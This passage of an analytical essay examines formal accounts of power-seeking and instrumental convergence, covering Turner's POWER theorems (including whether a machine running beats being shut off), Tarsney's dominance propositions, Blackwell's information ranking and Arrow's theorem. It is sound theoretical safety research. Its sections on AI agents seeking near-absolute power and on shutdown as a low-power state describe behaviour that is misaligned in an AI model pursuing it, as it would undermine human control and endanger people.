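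However, ranking positions by average and by majority can give different results under a single weighting. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which an agent chooses between two actions. With independent uniform rewards, and in the limit of perfect patience, the first action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the second to a state with POWER 2/3. Yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

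TurnTrout (2019), in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, illustrates this with a choice of careers. (TurnTrout is the blogging name of Alexander Turner, lead author of the POWER paper.) A school leaver can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. College is still open after trade school, so trade school leaves more careers available. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, two thirds of goals favour going straight to college.

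The average and the majority disagree because the average reflects the size of each loss, while a majority count gives a slight delay the same weight as a lost career. For two thirds of goals, the best career requires college, and going to trade school first only causes a delay, which loses a very patient agent almost nothing. For the remaining third, the best career is the trade, and going to college leaves the agent with the second best of three careers, which lowers the value by 1/4 on average. A third of 1/4 is 1/12, the difference between 3/4 and 2/3.

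Rohin Shah, a co-author of the POWER paper who suggested the college story, makes a similar point in a comment on TurnTrout's post. Paths differ in expected reward even when each is judged by the goals it suits best, so a path's share of POWER needn't match the share of goals for which it is optimal.

The disagreement can be much more lopsided. Suppose college leads to nine careers and trade school still leads to one. Then going straight to college is better for 90% of goals, but trade school has slightly more POWER for a perfectly patient agent, 0.909 against 0.9. These goals are ordinary preferences among careers.

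The discount rate can also reverse the ranking. In the version with three careers, suppose that only the careers carry rewards and the schools are worth nothing. College then has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate, while trade school has 1/2 + γ²/4, which is 3/4 for a perfectly patient agent but falls below 2/3 once γ is less than about 0.82. POWER uses the same γ for every reward function, so choosing γ determines how much later rewards count under every goal. The discount rate is therefore part of the weighting. Tarsney observes that the approach also assumes that the agent maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards. Goals about the order in which things happen don't fit this unless each state includes a record of the past.

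Whether to use averages or majorities depends on the purpose. The share of goals that favour each action is the better guide to what an unknown agent will do next. The average is usually better for judging how well placed a person is, because it reflects how much that person stands to gain or lose. TurnTrout had hoped for a theorem that agents seek out the future states with the most power. After Shah and another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, pointed out a problem with his reading of an earlier result, he accepted that the career example rules out such a theorem, because a powerful state may be too far out of the way.

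Majority comparisons can also form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet found for elections in the eighteenth century. Suppose Xavier can secure only outcome x, Yasmin only y and Zoe only z. A third of the weight is on a goal that ranks x above y above z, a third on one that ranks y above z above x, and a third on one that ranks z above x above y. Two thirds of the weight then favours Xavier over Yasmin, two thirds favours Yasmin over Zoe, and two thirds favours Zoe over Xavier. So a majority of the weight favours someone else over whichever person we call the most powerful. Adding the three reverse orders with equal weight would make the weighting symmetric and turn every comparison into a tie.

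## Can positions be ranked without any weighting?

The power of two positions can be compared without any weighting when one serves every goal at least as well as the other. The first then dominates the second, as C dominates A and B in the example with three positions. But dominance can leave some pairs of positions unranked, so its value depends on how many of the comparisons that people care about can be settled this way.

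### Inclusion and interiority

Tarsney makes dominance precise by saying that position P includes position Q when every lottery available to Q's holder is also available to P's holder (L(Q) ⊆ L(P)). These include lotteries an agent can make by randomising among its own plans. The holder of A can secure x or y, and can also toss a coin between them, so A includes the position whose holder must accept that toss.

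The proof that inclusion brings dominance has two parts. First, no goal does worse in P, because the best lottery for it in Q is also available in P. Second, some goals do strictly better in P if it offers a lottery l that Q lacks. Agents can randomise, so any mixture of two lotteries in L(Q) is also in L(Q), which makes L(Q) convex. A flat surface can always separate a convex set from a point outside it, and here that surface corresponds to a utility function that gives l a higher expected utility than anything in L(Q). If the gap is δ, changing each of the function's values by less than δ/2 leaves l with the highest expected utility, so P is strictly better for a whole region of goals.

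Conversely, by the same geometry, if Q offers even one lottery that P lacks, some goal favours Q. So one position can dominate another only if it offers every lottery the other does.

This supports only a modest prediction about an agent with unknown goals. Tarsney's Proposition 1 covers an agent that tosses a coin when two options tie and whose goal comes from a symmetric distribution that gives some probability to every region of goals. If P includes Q and offers something more, this agent is more likely than not to choose P. Suppose it chooses between C and A, and its utilities are independent uniform draws. A third of the time, z is its best outcome and it chooses C. Otherwise the two positions tie and it tosses a coin, so it chooses C two thirds of the time. If nearly all goals had two equally good best outcomes, it would choose C barely more than half the time.

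His second relation, interiority, is more demanding because it requires L(Q) to lie inside L(P) with room to spare on every side. Suppose Q's holder must accept an equal chance of each of three outcomes, while P's holder may first move five percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. If the outcomes are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 under some goal, the highest expected value available is 0.5 in Q and 0.55 in P. The general proof similarly starts with the best lottery in Q and shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The spare room guarantees that the improved lottery is available in P. P is therefore strictly better than Q under every goal that doesn't value all the outcomes equally, and the conclusion of Proposition 2 is that the agent chooses P with probability 1.

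Such an agent would also take some risk to get from Q to P. In the example, any agent with preferences among the outcomes would accept up to about a 7% chance of its own worst outcome, and some would accept up to 13%. Inclusion alone doesn't guarantee this, since an agent with no use for the extra options won't risk anything for them.

Neither proof uses the symmetry assumption. Proposition 1 needs a distribution that rules out no region of goals, and Proposition 2 needs only that agents aren't indifferent to everything.

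### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney thinks these two relations cover several of the things that Omohundro and Bostrom expected most agents to want, including survival. A destroyed agent has a single lottery left, which is whatever the world does without it. If a surviving agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, its options would include the destroyed agent's only option.

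He calls this "a modicum of idealization", but for some goals it is more than that, because an idle agent still uses electricity and other people still react to its existence. The inclusion holds only if doing nothing while alive has the same results as being dead.

A free hint about which of two doors hides a prize helps both people who want the prize and people who want to avoid it. Without the hint, either door gives a 50% chance of the prize. If the hint is right 80% of the time, following it gives an 80% chance and doing the opposite gives 20%. Anyone can still ignore the hint and keep the 50% chance, so it leaves no one worse off. Tarsney connects this with I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for someone who maximises expected utility.

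Information is seldom free in this sense. Gathering it takes time, and learning something can remove an outcome from the list. For example, a reader who wants to be surprised by a novel's ending can't ignore being told what happens.

All-purpose resources are the weakest of the three cases. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing power may extend an agent's options in every direction, but he describes the connection as more tenuous. One difficulty is that giving money away isn't quite the same as never having had it. For example, someone who wants to know whether their friends would stay loyal through real poverty can't find out by hiding a fortune.

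Tarsney's definition creates a further problem, which he doesn't discuss. Suppose the list of outcomes records whether there is a storm on Neptune tomorrow. No amount of money changes the chance of a storm, so all positions are equally good for a goal that concerns only the storm. If the list contains anything the agent can't influence, no position can extend another in every direction, and Proposition 2 never applies. Leaving such things off the list avoids the problem, but the result then covers only goals about things the agent can affect.

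### Blackwell's ranking of information

Statisticians faced a similar problem in judging which of two sources of information is better without knowing how they would be used. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. A decision based on a source has an expected loss for each possible state of the world. One source is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, every combination of expected losses attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. This is also a ranking by inclusion, with decision problems in place of goals.

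Blackwell's theorem gives a way to check this. In its modern form, as stated in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026), every decision maker does at least as well with the first source exactly when the second is a "garbling" of it. That means somebody could reproduce the second source by adding random noise to the first, without knowing the truth. For example, reversing the 80% hint one time in six gives a hint that is right 70% of the time. The 80% hint is therefore at least as good for every purpose, and we can establish this without checking each purpose separately. In 1951 Blackwell proved the harder direction of the theorem only for cases with two possible truths. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) established the general result, extending earlier proofs by Sherman and Stein.

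The theorem leaves many sources unranked. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls the ordering "quite demanding" for this reason. The amount of information each source carries is not enough to rank the remaining pairs, because *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) points out that relevance to the decision matters too. A record of someone's exact birthday contains more information than a record of their blood group, but a surgeon giving them a transfusion would want the blood group.

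Statisticians can rank more pairs by considering fewer decision problems, because fewer problems can then give conflicting rankings. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes an ordering due to Lehmann that covers only problems in which higher actions are more valuable in higher states, such as deciding how much stock to buy when demand may be high or low. It therefore ranks more pairs than Blackwell's ordering.

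Power can be ranked in the same way. Foster (2010), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, compares sets of options relative to a collection of preference orderings. One set offers more effective freedom than another if, for every ordering in the collection, it contains an option ranked above everything in the other set. The ranking depends on the collection, and with a single ordering, the set with the better best option ranks higher. Leaving an ordering out of the collection gives it a weight of zero. This can allow more sets to be ranked against each other, which is useful when there are good reasons for the exclusions, but the ranking is no longer free of weighting.

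### How much dominance leaves unranked

A president can do many things that a prisoner can't. But if the prisoner can spend this evening at the prison chess club and the president can't, neither position dominates the other. A single option that the president lacks is enough to rule out dominance, however trivial it seems, because some goal depends entirely on it.

Dominance ranks a smaller share of pairs as the number of outcomes grows. Suppose each position is a set of outcomes that its holder can secure for certain. With three outcomes there are seven possible positions, and dominance ranks 12 of the 21 pairs, or 57%. With ten outcomes it ranks about 11% of pairs, and with twenty about 0.6%. Real choices aren't random pairs of sets, and some, such as keeping a spare key, are close to pure gains. But most important choices involve giving something up. Taking a job abroad rules out staying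 at home, and Tarsney mentions that pursuing power can rule out a quiet private life.

He defends his results by comparing them with other idealised theorems. Theorems about free information and infinitely repeated games are informative, even though information is almost never free and no game repeats for ever. The comparison seems fair where an agent gives up very little, whatever its goal. It is less helpful for the president and the prisoner, because the option the president lacks is negligible only to people who don't care about it.

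Tarsney also tries looser relations that let outcomes swap places before the comparison. These rank more pairs, but they do so by treating outcomes as interchangeable. His raffle example shows that even symmetric weightings can produce different rankings.

### Absolute power

Dominance is much more informative in the extreme case of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. In the example, the holder of C has absolute power. It includes the options of every other position, so no other position can serve any goal better.

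Absolute power in this sense doesn't require control over other people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose each goal is scored on a scale from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. If an agent can bring about any outcome with a probability of at least 99%, its position is worth at least 0.99 by every goal. No position is worth more than 1, so moving to another would gain the agent at most 0.01. Tarsney concludes that if future AI agents have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the gaps in the ranking may not matter much for predicting what they will do.

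The difficulty is that an agent usually chooses whether to *try* for absolute power, and an attempt can fail. Suppose the attempt succeeds with probability q. Success is worth 1, failure is worth f, and leaving things alone is worth v. Trying is better when

q + (1 − q) · f > v.

If success is worth 1, an agent that expects 0.2 from leaving things alone and 0 from failing should try whenever its chance of success is above 20%. An agent that expects 0.9 from leaving things alone needs a chance above 90%. If failure would still leave the second agent with 0.8, its threshold falls to 50%.

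So dominance ranks success, but not the attempt, above the status quo. Tarsney allows for this when he makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power has very large downsides. He adds that the prediction is weaker in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to absolute power. The number of goals for which an attempt would be worthwhile depends on how many already have good prospects without it, and working that out requires a weighting of goals.

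An agent might also object to seeking power as such. Tarsney accepts that no prediction could then be certain, since the aversion could be arbitrarily strong. But he thinks an observer who knows nothing about the agent's preferences should consider an attraction to power-seeking just as likely. That assumption is reasonable under complete ignorance, but it would be a poor one for an AI whose developers had trained it to avoid seeking power.

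### Judging by the worst-served goal

A more ambitious approach ranks every pair of positions by how well each serves the goal it serves worst. This seems to avoid weights, because it doesn't average anything. In the original example, C scores 1, while A scores 0 because of the z-goal and B scores 0 because of the other two goals.

The rule depends heavily on which goals are on the list. Adding one goal that no position can serve at all reduces every score to 0, so C ties with the rest.

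Ranking positions by their worst score also requires a common scale for the goals' utilities. In the raffle, Position 1 scores 1 on the easy goal and 1/3 on the hard goal, while Position 2 scores 5/6 and 1/2. The worst scores are 1/3 and 1/2, so Position 2 is ahead. Multiplying the hard goal's utilities by ten changes the worst scores to 1 and 5/6, both from the easy goal, which puts Position 1 ahead.

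A result Blackwell proved in 1951 helps explain why the rule can't do without such choices. He compared sources of information by their worst expected loss across the possible truths. He showed that one source does at least as well as another by this test in every decision problem exactly when it ranks at least as high in his partial ordering. The worst-case test ranks every pair only after someone fixes the decision problem.

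In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) used worst-case reasoning to prepare an agent for unknown goals. Before it is given a reward function, the agent practises in an environment and learns a set of "skills", or ways of behaving, chosen so that the states it visits reveal as much as possible about which skill it is using. The researchers prove that the average of these skills is the best starting point against an adversary who picks the reward function afterwards. "Best" means that it minimises the worst-case sum of the regret, which is the reward the agent misses by falling short of the best behaviour, and a penalty for moving away from the starting point. If an agent could stay for ever in any of three states, the best starting point would be to spend a third of its time in each.

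The skills don't cover every goal. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, outside special cases, there are at most as many distinct skills as states, whereas the number of behaviours that are best for some reward function can grow exponentially. With ten states and two actions, there are at most ten skills but there can be as many as 1,024 such behaviours. They also call their model of how the agent adapts somewhat unrealistic, because it directly adjusts how often the agent visits each state and leaves out the work of learning to do so.

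The theorem gives a guarantee without any probability distribution over reward functions. But it relies on a fixed list of states and on a particular measure of the cost of adapting, expressed in the same units as reward. It also compares only starting points within one environment, so it can't be used to determine which of two environments gives an agent more power.

### Goals as voters

Majority rule needs no common scale, but it can produce cycles, as it did for Xavier, Yasmin and Zoe under the orders x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such a cycle among three older language models tested on formal logic. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length of output, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. When they searched combinations of three measures of accuracy and efficiency, they found cycles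 in 51 of 57 subjects.

Ranking people by points avoids cycles. If each person gets 2 points for each goal on which they rank first, 1 for second and 0 for third, Xavier, Yasmin and Zoe tie on 3 points each. Suppose Walt joins the comparison, and his only outcome comes immediately below Xavier's in every goal's order. With points now running from 3 down to 0, Xavier gets 6, Zoe 5, Yasmin 4 and Walt 3. Adding Walt, who is less powerful than Xavier, has made Xavier the most powerful of the original three.

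The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the trouble goes beyond these two rules. His theorem is about combining voters' rankings into one social ranking. With goals as the voters and positions as the candidates, his five conditions become:

| Condition | Applied to positions |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works however the goals rank the positions |
| Social ordering | The result is a complete ranking without cycles |
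| Weak Pareto | If every goal strictly favours P over Q, P ranks above Q |
| Non-dictatorship | No single goal always gets its way when it strictly favours one position |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of P and Q depends only on how each goal orders those two |

No rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three positions and a finite number of goals, at least two. This rules out a complete ranking of positions only if all five conditions are reasonable for ranking positions, which is a separate question from whether they are reasonable for elections.

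Three of Arrow's conditions carry over easily. The rule is supposed to produce a complete ranking, and weak Pareto is a form of dominance. Non-dictatorship is needed because a ranking dictated by one goal would measure power relative to that goal rather than general power.

Independence seems right in Walt's case, but it is a stronger condition than it first appears. Because each goal contributes only an order, the rule can't consider how much better one position is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) reports Amartya Sen's finding that including this information doesn't avoid the impossibility unless it is comparable between voters. Goals would likewise need a common scale. With one, we can average across goals, and Arrow's theorem is no longer an obstacle.

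Unrestricted domain is the most doubtful condition. Arrow wanted a rule that would work whatever people turned out to prefer, and people can change their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by the philosopher Susan Hurley to treating moral criteria as voters, which is that a criterion can rank a given set of alternatives in only one way. The same seems true of goals. If the x-goal favoured z instead, it would be a different goal. Dominance also restricts the possible rankings, since no goal can rank A strictly above C.

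One reply is to keep the goals fixed and require the rule to handle any possible positions. Economists don't normally read the condition this way, but other theorems come close to what the reply needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of Arrow's result, proved in 1976, that need only a single set of rankings. They replace independence with neutrality, which here would mean that if every goal ranks P and Q the same way it ranks R and S, the rule must do so too. Neutrality forbids the rule from considering what the outcomes are, so someone who thinks that recovering from an illness matters more than a choice of tea has no reason to accept it.

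Arrow's theorem also assumes finitely many voters, and there are infinitely many possible goals. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) uses this gap in a related problem, treating environments as voters on which of two agents is more intelligent. With infinitely many voters, some rules meet Arrow's other conditions without a dictator. These rules rely on an ultrafilter, under which, for every set of voters, either that set or everyone outside it is decisive. Mathematicians can prove that suitable ultrafilters exist, but nobody can write one down. An ultrafilter is in effect an extreme weighting, in which every set of goals has either all the weight or none. Alexander doesn't describe it this way, but if this reading is right, his method avoids Arrow's theorem by reintroducing a weighting.

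Majority rule works in some cases. Suppose several positions differ only in how much money they bring, none of it can be given away, and each goal has an ideal amount, with positions getting steadily worse for that goal on either side of it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences like these, there is never a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. If the voters are three goals whose ideals are £10, £50 and £90, the position with £50 comes first. If the third goal counts three times as much as each of the others, the position with £90 comes first instead.

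## Does treating all outcomes alike supply a neutral weighting?

Dominance doesn't rank A and B because each offers an outcome that the other lacks. One way to rank them is to treat all the outcomes alike. A's holder can secure two of the three outcomes and B's holder only one, so if nobody knows which outcome the holder wants, A seems more likely to provide it.

This reasoning uses the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. For example, someone who knows only that a die has six faces would give each face a probability of 1/6. Goals don't come in a short list like the faces of a die, so the principle needs a different form. If an observer has no idea which outcomes an agent wants, they have no reason to think the agent values x at 1, y at 0.5 and z at 0 rather than z at 1, y at 0.5 and x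 at 0. Swapping the outcomes in a goal should therefore leave its probability unchanged, which is what it means for a weighting to be symmetric.

### Rearranging the rewards

Turner and colleagues start from any weighting, not just a symmetric one, and ask what happens when they swap the rewards among outcomes.

Suppose x and y are states that a running machine can stay in or move between, and z is the state of being permanently off. Running then corresponds to position A and being off to position B. With the three all-or-nothing goals, the machine's POWER is a + b while it runs and c when it is off, at every discount rate. If the weights on the x-, y- and z-goals are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, being off gives more POWER. But there are six ways to arrange those three weights:

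| x-goal | y-goal | z-goal | POWER while running | POWER when off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The six weightings form an orbit, the set of all weightings you can get from one by changing which states receive which rewards. Turner and colleagues compare the next step to a vote among the orbit's members, and here running wins four to two.

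Orbits differ in size. If all the weight is on the z-goal, the orbit has three members, one for each state that could take z's place. If the weights are equal, no rearrangement changes the weighting, so the orbit has one member. A weighting is symmetric exactly when its orbit has one member.

Turner and colleagues say that one state has at least as much POWER as another for "most" weightings if, in every orbit, at least as many weightings give the first state strictly more POWER as give it strictly less. This is a weak sense of "most" because ties count for neither side. For example, the orbit of a single goal that gives 1 to x and z and 0 to y has three members. Running and being off tie in the two members that reward z, and running is ahead only in the one that rewards x and y. Running therefore meets the condition in this orbit, although only a third of the orbit strictly favours it. Turner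 and colleagues' result that "at least half" of each orbit agrees means that at least half gives the favoured state at least as much POWER as the other, but not necessarily more.

### Why the position with more options never loses

Turner and colleagues prove that a position never loses the vote when its options "contain a copy of" the other position's options. An option here is a record of how often a plan would put the agent in each state, with later visits discounted. A copy is made by relabelling states, and the relabelling must consist of swaps between pairs of states, so that doing it twice restores the original labels. Options that are never uniquely best for any reward function don't need a copy. When the machine is off, its only option is to stay in z for ever. Swapping z with x turns this into staying in x for ever, which the running machine can choose, so the running machine's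 options contain a copy of the options it has when off. The reverse is false, because a single option can't match two.

Proposition 6.6 in the paper states that if the options in position P contain a copy of those in position Q, then P has at least as much POWER as Q for most weightings, at every discount rate. To see why, take a weighting D under which Q has more POWER, and let D′ be the weighting after the swap. P includes a copy of each of Q's options, and under D′ each copy earns what the original earned under D. So P does at least as well under D′ as Q did under D. Q's own options now earn what their copies in P used to earn, so Q does no better under D′ than P did under D. Putting these together gives

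POWER(P, D′) ≥ POWER(Q, D) > POWER(P, D) ≥ POWER(Q, D′).

The swap turns a weighting that favours Q into one that favours P. Swapping again recovers the original, so two different weightings that favour Q can't turn into the same one. The orbit therefore contains at least as many weightings that favour P as favour Q.

In the table, swapping x with z changes the weights from 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, which favours running. Swapping y with z gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which also favours running. Each weighting that favours being off therefore corresponds to two that favour running, which explains the margin of four to two.

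Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove more generally that if n different swaps each reverse the verdict and their results never coincide, the majority is at least n to one. In their simplest example, from the video game Pac-Man, the player can be killed by a ghost or survive to eat a cherry or an apple. Assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in every possible order gives six goals, and survival is best for four of them. The agent doesn't have to choose perfectly, but its choices do have to respond to the swaps, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that always picks the same action whatever its goal.

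### What the vote assumes

The theorem's strength is that it applies to every starting weighting. If being off gives more POWER under one weighting, the same numbers can be rearranged into a weighting under which it gives less.

It has a stronger consequence for symmetric weightings. A symmetric weighting is the only member of its orbit, so it must itself give P at least as much POWER as Q. Every symmetric weighting therefore gives A at least as much POWER as B, including the two that give different results for Tarsney's raffle.

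Treating all outcomes alike settles far more comparisons than dominance does. Suppose each position is the set of outcomes its holder can secure for certain. Swapping outcomes can always fit the smaller set inside the larger one, so symmetry ranks every pair of positions by their number of outcomes. By this test, a president with many options is more powerful than a prisoner with few, even if the prisoner can join the prison chess club and the president can't.

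The vote still involves a weighting. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it counts the members of an orbit equally, and that people may be more likely to specify some than others. Suppose the two weightings in the table that favour being off each have a probability of 30%, and the other four have 10% each. Being off then wins by 60% to 40%. Counting the members equally amounts to picking one with equal probability, and drawing a goal from the weighting picked is the same as drawing it from a symmetric weighting. So the vote still relies on the principle of indifference, even though the starting weighting can be anything.

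Anyone applying the principle must also decide what to treat alike. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Turner and Tadepalli consider a case where the other four all lead to death. Swapping rewards among the five actions favours those four by at least four to one, while swapping rewards among the later outcomes favours climbing down, because survival leaves more of them within reach.

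A second footnote by Turner and colleagues warns that the votes compare only two states at a time. Majorities for each step of a ranking don't guarantee a majority for the ranking as a whole. Their example with a left room, a right room and shutdown shows how this can happen. Leave out the starting state and the entrances, so that there are two states in each room plus shutdown, and consider a goal that rewards just one of these five. Its orbit has five members:

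- The left room has at least as much POWER as shutdown in four of them, the exception being the one that rewards shutdown.
- The right room has at least as much POWER as the left room in three of them, the exceptions being the two that reward a state in the left room.
- Only two members, those that reward a state in the right room, put all three positions in the expected order.

A symmetric weighting doesn't have this problem, because it gives each position a single average and the averages can't conflict.

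### Agreement across the whole space

The blog post *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power* objects that the theorem's sense of "most" weightings is quite far from what anyone would mean by the word. The theorem compares each weighting only with its own rearrangements, whereas we care about the whole space of weightings. The post proposes taking a broad prior over weightings and asking how probable it is that a weighting drawn from it favours P. It also suggests that the approach of Turner and colleagues comes close to assuming its conclusion, and objects that the swaps ignore how the states are connected.

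According to the post, Turner and colleagues told a reviewer that the space of weightings has no counterpart to a uniform measure. This is because the space has infinitely many dimensions. Halving the sides of a square leaves a quarter of its area, and halving the sides of a cube leaves an eighth of its volume. With infinitely many dimensions, nothing would be left, so we can't use volume to judge which regions are large.

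The post considers two substitutes and finds neither satisfactory. One draws a goal uniformly at random and puts all the weight on it, which is equivalent to using the uniform distribution over goals. The other is a Dirichlet process, a standard way of generating random distributions around a chosen centre. If that centre is the uniform distribution, averaging over the process gives the same result as the uniform distribution. The process also never generates smooth distributions, so it leaves out many weightings that a broad prior should include.

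The objection is right about the ordinary meaning of "most", but the theorem implies more about the whole space than the post allows, even without a uniform measure. Every weighting belongs to exactly one orbit. If P has at least as much POWER under at least half the weightings in each orbit, then it does under at least half of the whole space too, however much weight each orbit gets, provided that members of the same orbit count equally.

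The argument then depends on that proviso. Suppose a prior over weightings of the three goals selects, from every orbit, only members that give the z-goal the greatest weight. It covers every orbit but never selects the weightings that put the most weight on x or y, which are the ones that favour running in the table. So the complaint about assuming the conclusion is partly fair. Once the outcomes count equally, it is not very surprising that a position with more of them does well. But the theorem establishes which positions count as having more outcomes, which isn't obvious when plans take time and involve chance.

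Turner has since stressed that such results need a distribution. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026), he argues against the view that danger from AI lies in the space of possible plans, whatever the AI is like. The environment determines which plans are possible and what each one requires, but a claim about what most goals or plans lead to presupposes a distribution over them, and a uniform distribution is as much an assumption as any other.

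A commenter replies that someone who closes a door between two equal containers of gas will almost never trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. A good first explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven, even though a clever device could in principle produce one. But this example relies on an overwhelming majority, and a two-to-one majority is much easier to overturn. The larger majorities that Turner and Tadepalli prove are harder to overturn, because members of the minority would need many times the weight of the others.

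### What a random agent would choose

Tarsney asks how likely an agent with an unknown goal is to choose one position over another. He calls a goal randomly generated if it comes from a distribution that meets these conditions:

- **Symmetric.** Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same utilities in a different arrangement.
- **Regular.** Every region of possible goals has some probability. With n outcomes and utilities between 0 and 1, each goal is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and any part of the cube that has volume must have a probability above zero.
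- **Almost surely non-uniform.** Goals that value every outcome equally have a total probability of zero, since a system with such a goal has nothing to pursue and hardly counts as an agent.

He deliberately adds nothing more, not even that goals are spread evenly over the cube.

Tarsney then loosens the inclusion and interiority relations by allowing outcomes to be relabelled. P ranks at least as high as Q by permuted inclusion if some relabelling of the outcomes turns every lottery available in Q into one available in P. He reasons that a notion of power meant for predicting agents with unknown goals shouldn't depend on which outcomes they can bring about.

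His Proposition 3 holds for relabellings that consist of swaps. In that case, a random agent is at least as likely to choose P as Q. For every goal under which Q is better than its relabelled copy, there is an equally likely goal under which the copy is better than Q. P contains everything in the copy, and any extra lotteries can only make P more attractive.

But those extra lotteries need not make P *more* likely to be chosen. Tarsney shows this with a choice between one lottery and two:

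| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q's only lottery | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| P's first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| P's second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping x and y turns Q's lottery into P's first one, so P contains a copy of Q plus another lottery. An agent that prefers x to y chooses Q, and an agent that prefers y to x chooses P. Symmetry makes the two preferences equally likely. P's second lottery appeals only to agents that would have chosen P anyway.

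However, the extra lottery raises P's average. An agent that prefers y gains a third of the difference in value between x and y by having P instead of Q, while an agent that prefers x loses only a sixth of the difference. So every symmetric weighting gives P a higher average than Q, unless it puts all its weight on agents that are indifferent between x and y, even though a random agent is no more likely to choose P than Q.

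Permuted interiority is a stricter condition, which requires the relabelled copy of Q to lie inside P's set of lotteries with room to spare on every side. By Proposition 4, a random agent is then strictly more likely to choose P. Suppose P's holder starts with the lottery that gives x a third, y a half and z a sixth, and may move five percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Agents that prefer y still choose P. So do agents that only slightly prefer x, because the freedom to move some probability is worth more to them than Q's better chance of x.

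For an agent that prefers x to y, Q's advantage is a sixth of the utility difference between them, while P's spare room is worth a twentieth of the utility range from the agent's worst outcome to its best. P is therefore better unless the utility of x exceeds that of y by at least 30% of that range. A random agent with independent uniform utilities chooses P 60% of the time, but this falls to barely more than half if nearly all goals put the middle outcome halfway between the best and the worst.

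Tarsney's general proof also relies on agents that are close to indifferent. Under some goals, Q and its relabelled copy are equally good, and P is better than both because of the room around the copy. P is also better than both under nearby goals that make Q slightly better than the copy. Regularity gives those nearby goals positive probability, so counting them for P instead of Q breaks the tie.

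Tarsney states both propositions for any relabelling, which is too general. Suppose one lottery gives x, y and z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Moving each probability along one place gives 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. If nearly all the weight is on goals of getting a single outcome, divided equally among the three, agents that want x choose the original, while agents that want y or z choose the relabelled version. The relabelled version is chosen about two thirds of the time, although Proposition 3 implies that the two are equally likely to be chosen. Moving the probabilities along once more gives a third lottery, which beats the second by the same margin but loses to the first. This is a cycle like the one among Xavier, Yasmin and Zoe. Swaps can't cause such a cycle, since repeating a swap undoes it. Turner and colleagues avoid the problem by building swaps into their definition of a copy.

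Averages avoid it too. All three lotteries have the same average utility under any symmetric weighting.

### One weighting or many?

Symmetry gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the same utilities, but it doesn't determine how much weight each set of utilities gets. With three outcomes, the worst can be scaled to 0 and the best to 1, which leaves the middle one with some value m. For any given m, symmetry makes all six arrangements of these values equally likely. It leaves open whether m is usually close to 0, close to 1 or somewhere in between.

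Suppose the raffle has three tickets, and a goal assigns utility 1 to the best, m to the middle one and 0 to the worst. The holder of Position 1, who may remove a ticket, has an average utility of 0.5 + 0.5m. The holder of Position 2, who may add two copies of a ticket, has 0.6 + 0.2m. Across goals, Position 1 has the higher average utility if m averages more than a third, and Position 2 does if m averages less.

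Applying the principle of indifference again, this time to m, does not settle which position leads. An observer who knows nothing about m also knows nothing about its cube root, and could apply the principle to either. If m is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it averages 0.5, and Position 1 leads by 0.75 to 0.70. If the cube root is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, m averages 0.25, and Position 2 leads by 0.65 to 0.625. Swapping outcomes leaves the problem unchanged, but no similar symmetry connects a middling outcome worth 0.2 with one worth 0.8.

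Treating outcomes alike therefore allows infinitely many weightings and gives no reason to prefer one to another. Someone who accepts the list of outcomes and agrees that everything on it deserves equal treatment can rank A above B without choosing one of these weightings. To rank the two positions in the raffle, however, that person also has to decide how good middling outcomes usually are.

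## Does the ranking depend on how outcomes are described?

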